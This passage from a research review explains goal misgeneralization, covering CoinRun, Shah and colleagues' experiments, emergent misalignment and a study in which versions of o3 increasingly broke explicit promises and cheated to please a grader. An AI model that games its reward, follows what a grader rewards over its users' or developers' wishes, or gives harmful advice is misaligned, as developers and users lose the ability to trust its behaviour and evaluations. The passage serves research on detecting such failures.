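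The two definitions can classify the same behavior differently. Suppose an agent is meant to collect a coin but runs past it, and the coin is on a ledge that the agent could not learn to reach without extensive retraining. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent acts purposefully and gets no reward. Shah and colleagues' definition would count it as a capability failure.

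They also differ over supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers, as on SCAN and PCFG SET. Langosco and colleagues think capabilities and goals are hard to separate in that setting. In reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns a reward. Shah and colleagues also apply their definition to image classifiers. One classifier called any picture with snow in it a wolf, and they describe it as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow.

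An experiment in a 3D world shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is capability misgeneralization. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following the bot even though it could observe the penalties it received.

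### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

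The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to going right.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go to it in the test, and more randomization helped further. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins hit the coin more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident. This agent had therefore not learned to ignore the coin completely.

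Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and ten random seeds. Their agent, trained with the coin always at the end, scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. But when they placed the training coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, which made "go right to the end" an unreliable rule, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

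### Several rules that fit the same data

Shah and colleagues explain goal misgeneralization with a general account of learning. Two versions of a network can perform equally well in training but differently in testing. Training can produce either version, depending on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others.

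They illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from a traveler's past choices. It gives each flight a score by multiplying the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night (1 or 0) by learned weights:

- Intended rule: −1 × cost − 5 × stops − 3 × night
- Learned rule: 1 × cost − 5 × stops + 2 × night

The first six flights in the table come from Shah and colleagues' training data. The last two are an invented new case.

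| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Intended score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, chosen | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First trip, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First trip, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip, chosen | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip, rejected | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip, rejected | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| New trip, cheap day flight | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
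| New trip, expensive night flight | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |

Both rules predict the traveler's past choices perfectly, because each time the traveler chose the only nonstop flight. On the new trip, both flights are nonstop, and the learned rule selects the expensive night flight, which the traveler would like less.

Failures to compose can have the same structure as goal misgeneralization. On PCFG SET, a model can apply operations one at a time or fuse common pairs, and both strategies work until experimenters test it on a pair they withheld from training. Chance also affects which solution a network learns, as it did for Liška and colleagues' networks on the lookup-table task.

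Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it generalized by color and not by shape. This choice has no correct answer unless someone states which feature matters, whereas a test of systematicity has one because a phrase like "brown cat" has a definite meaning for anyone who knows the two words and the grammar.

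A bias found in one network may not apply to another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, including ones with unfamiliar colors and shapes. Shape generally influenced the agents more than color. Brown and Young used different images and a different selection of objects from Langosco and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither was a safe basis for predicting the other.

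Brown and Young trained most of the agents on one goal and then on another. They also found that the agents still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Developers who looked only at the final stage of training would miss part of what determined such agents' behavior in new situations.

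Goal misgeneralization can also occur when the training data is unambiguous. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chased it. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then continued to collect shields at the expense of apples, even though apples had earned a reward in training and shields never had. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

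Another of their experiments is closer to the compositional tests. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, such as "x + y − 3". The model had to ask for the unknown values before answering. It handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. The model could do the arithmetic and handle longer problems than those in its prompt, but it behaved as if it always had to ask at least one question.

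### What a drop in accuracy leaves out

Suppose an agent collects the coin in 95% of training levels but only 20% of test levels. These numbers don't show whether, in the test levels it failed, it fell into pits or ran past the coin to the end of the level. Sequence accuracy on SCAN has the same limitation. A network that scores 1% on new "jump" commands may be producing disordered output or consistently following a rule the experimenters did not intend.

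The PCFG SET exceptions test, in which the Amsterdam group gave a few pairs of operations an irregular meaning, avoids this problem by sorting answers into three groups. CoinRun outcomes fall into similar groups.

| Test | Correct | Competent but different | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG SET, "reverse echo A B C" | A B C C, the exception | C C B A, the regular answer | Any other output |
| CoinRun, coin moved | Reaches the coin | Reaches the end without the coin | Dies or gets stuck |

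When the transformer's overgeneralization peaked, it got at least 88% of the exceptions wrong because it was competently applying the rule it had learned elsewhere. The recurrent network's later errors often fitted neither the rule nor the exception, so its accuracy could have been just as low for a different reason, and accuracy alone would not distinguish the two.

The comparison has limits. The exceptions were in the PCFG SET training data, so the errors on them were not out-of-distribution failures. The Amsterdam group regarded the regular answers as a good sign, whereas running past the coin is a failure. An answer in the last column may also come from a consistent rule that nobody has looked for.

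Langosco and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately in CoinRun, on different levels. They measured how often agents died or got stuck in the training environments, and how often agents missed the coin and reached the end in the test environments. A fuller comparison would report all three outcomes for the same test levels.

Researchers could score other compositional tests this way if they listed the likely wrong rules in advance. Lake and Baroni did something similar when they counted how often people and networks turned each invented word into exactly one colored circle. Such errors suggest the learner is following a simpler rule, while scattered errors suggest it has no stable rule for the new combination.

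### CoinRun on the GenBench axes

GenBench classifies language research, so CoinRun falls outside its review. Its definitions can still be applied to the experiment, and they suggest these labels:

| Axis | Label for CoinRun | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Intrinsic, as the closest fit | The test asks whether the agent learned the intended task or a shortcut |
| Generalization type | Robustness | The agent relied on an accidental pattern in the training levels |
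| Shift type | Covariate | The coin's position changes, but the task does not |
| Shift source | Fully generated | A program produces the levels, and the researchers choose where the coin goes |
| Shift locus | Train–test | The agent learns on one set of levels and plays another, with no pretraining |

GenBench's motivation label fits goal misgeneralization worst. Langosco and colleagues studied the problem because a capable agent with the wrong goal could do great harm, but GenBench's four motivations don't include safety. "Intrinsic" covers what the agent learned, and "practical" could cover where people can use it. Someone looking through GenBench's collection for experiments motivated by safety would have no label to search by.

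The labels also describe the test, not its result. They would be the same if the agent had fallen into the first pit, so they cannot distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization. The taxonomy would need another entry for the kind of failure, which could use the three outcomes in the previous table.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify in GenBench, where a shift is assumed to come from data that someone chose, collected or generated. In the experiment with shields, the agent caused the shift between the 25th step and the 200th by destroying the monsters. Nobody else changed the environment, and none of the four shift sources describes this case.

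### When better capabilities make the outcome worse

For most failures to compose, improving the network's ability to generalize is a good thing. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that this may not hold when the goal is wrong. They describe an agent that plans using two learned models:

- A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action.
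- A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates how much reward the agent would get in that state.

The agent uses its transition model to predict the results of different action sequences, rates those results with its reward model, and chooses the highest-rated sequence. A better transition model should make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the agent will also be better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

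In the earlier ten-step calculation, raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 98% more than doubles the chance that an agent completes its plan, even when the plan serves the wrong goal.

Whether competence makes a misgeneralized goal more harmful depends on what the agent can do in its environment. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the spheres, an agent that skillfully followed the wrong guide accumulated a large penalty, while one that did nothing or moved randomly would usually have scored 0 or 1. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin loses no more than one that falls into a pit.

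Ngo and colleagues claim only that better capabilities could worsen the outcome. A change in architecture or training might also improve the reward model, and then the agent's goal would generalize better too. But capabilities and goals won't necessarily improve together, so a high score on a compositional test is not evidence that a system will use its abilities as intended.

### Whether an agent has a goal at all

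Critics can object that using the word "goal" goes beyond what the experiments show. Langosco and colleagues tested this objection in CoinRun, where an agent that seems to be moving right might really be looking for the wall beside the coin. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 runs in which the agent reached it, the agent passed through and continued to the right.

The training method also used a second component, a "critic", which estimated how much reward the agent could still expect. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so it is hard to attribute a single goal to the whole system. They say that other goals may also explain the agent's behavior, and that for their purposes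 it is enough to find one plausible unintended goal.

Shah and colleagues accept that several goals can fit the same behavior. To reduce this ambiguity, they require that a model perform nearly perfectly on some nontrivial task in the new setting. This excludes aimless behavior, but other behavior can still be interpreted in more than one way. For example, they discuss InstructGPT, which was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative even when the information is harmful. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so such an answer may have earned a high rating in training.

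In that case, the feedback would be at fault. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which a system does well by the measure its developers chose but not by what they wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct, but the system does badly even by that measure once the situation changes. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the raters judged such answers, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

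Brown and Young offer some support for speaking of goals. They gave each object a score for each agent and tested whether the scores could predict the agent's choices by the formula

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If an agent's choices on different pairs were unrelated, no set of scores would fit them. The formula correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting the scores. The agents' choices in new mazes were therefore orderly, although nothing in training had required this. But having stable preferences among colored shapes is much simpler than planning toward a distant outcome.

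Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, judged the examples of goal misgeneralization to be "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". The review found much stronger evidence for specification gaming. It suggested that the evidence for goal misgeneralization might be weak because the problem does not affect AI systems, or because it affects them only once they are more goal-directed. Shah and colleagues also noted that they had designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples give little indication of how often it happens in practice. Later research on language models provides more evidence, though mostly about related problems.

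### Narrow training and broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had trained to write insecure code without warning the user also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Brown and Young cite the work among several findings of unexpected and often concerning behavior in models that undergo further training.

As with CoinRun, the training data can be described as fitting more than one rule. "Write insecure code" and "behave harmfully" both fit examples of harmful code, and some of the models' behavior followed the broader rule. But the result does not meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback, because the researchers trained the models on bad behavior. That behavior spread further than expected.

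Emergent misalignment also suggests that broad generalization is not always desirable, because the model generalizes more broadly than its developers wanted. Compositional tests, by contrast, penalize a network for learning a rule too narrowly, for example by treating "jump" as a command that cannot combine with others.

### Reward-seeking in language models

Developers often score a language model's answers with an automated grader during reinforcement learning. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and compares it with CoinRun because in both cases a model produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

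To separate the two explanations, they changed what the models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents:

1. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. In the other set, the preferences are the other way around.

The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a model might detect the test and change its behavior to match what the evaluators seemed to want. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

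| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version mostly followed the grader in both conditions, so neither "honest" nor "dishonest" alone describes it. It would have looked trustworthy in an evaluation that used only the second set of documents.

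The change extended beyond promises to matters of style. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers on choices such as which quotation marks to use. When the conflict in the documents was between two parties other than the grader, the models' choices changed little during training. In a separate experiment with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

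These are good measurements of how much a belief about the grader affects behavior, because the two copies differ only in the documents they learned from. They are weaker evidence about the models people use, because the o3 versions had not received safety training and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The invented documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

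The CoinRun agent did badly by its own training reward once the coin moved, so training on levels with moved coins could correct it. By contrast, a model that seeks reward and correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on any new training task. As Højmark and colleagues point out, adding more varied examples may therefore not remove the tendency to seek reward.

*Physics of RL*, which presents a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking can be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

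This doesn't contradict the CoinRun result. Moving the coin made one shortcut, "go right", unreliable. Training on many different tasks makes most task-specific shortcuts unreliable, but "find out what earns a reward" works in all of them. Researchers who add variety to training data therefore need to check which rules still fit the new data, both when they want a network to compose and when they want an agent to pursue the right goal. The explanation is plausible, but a toy model cannot show how strong the effect is in a large language model.

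Researchers have begun to measure such effects directly. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such changes, and they tested it on several kinds of training. They hope measurements will give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. If the method works well, developers could identify which part of the training favors an unwanted trait and change that part before the trait appears in an untested situation.
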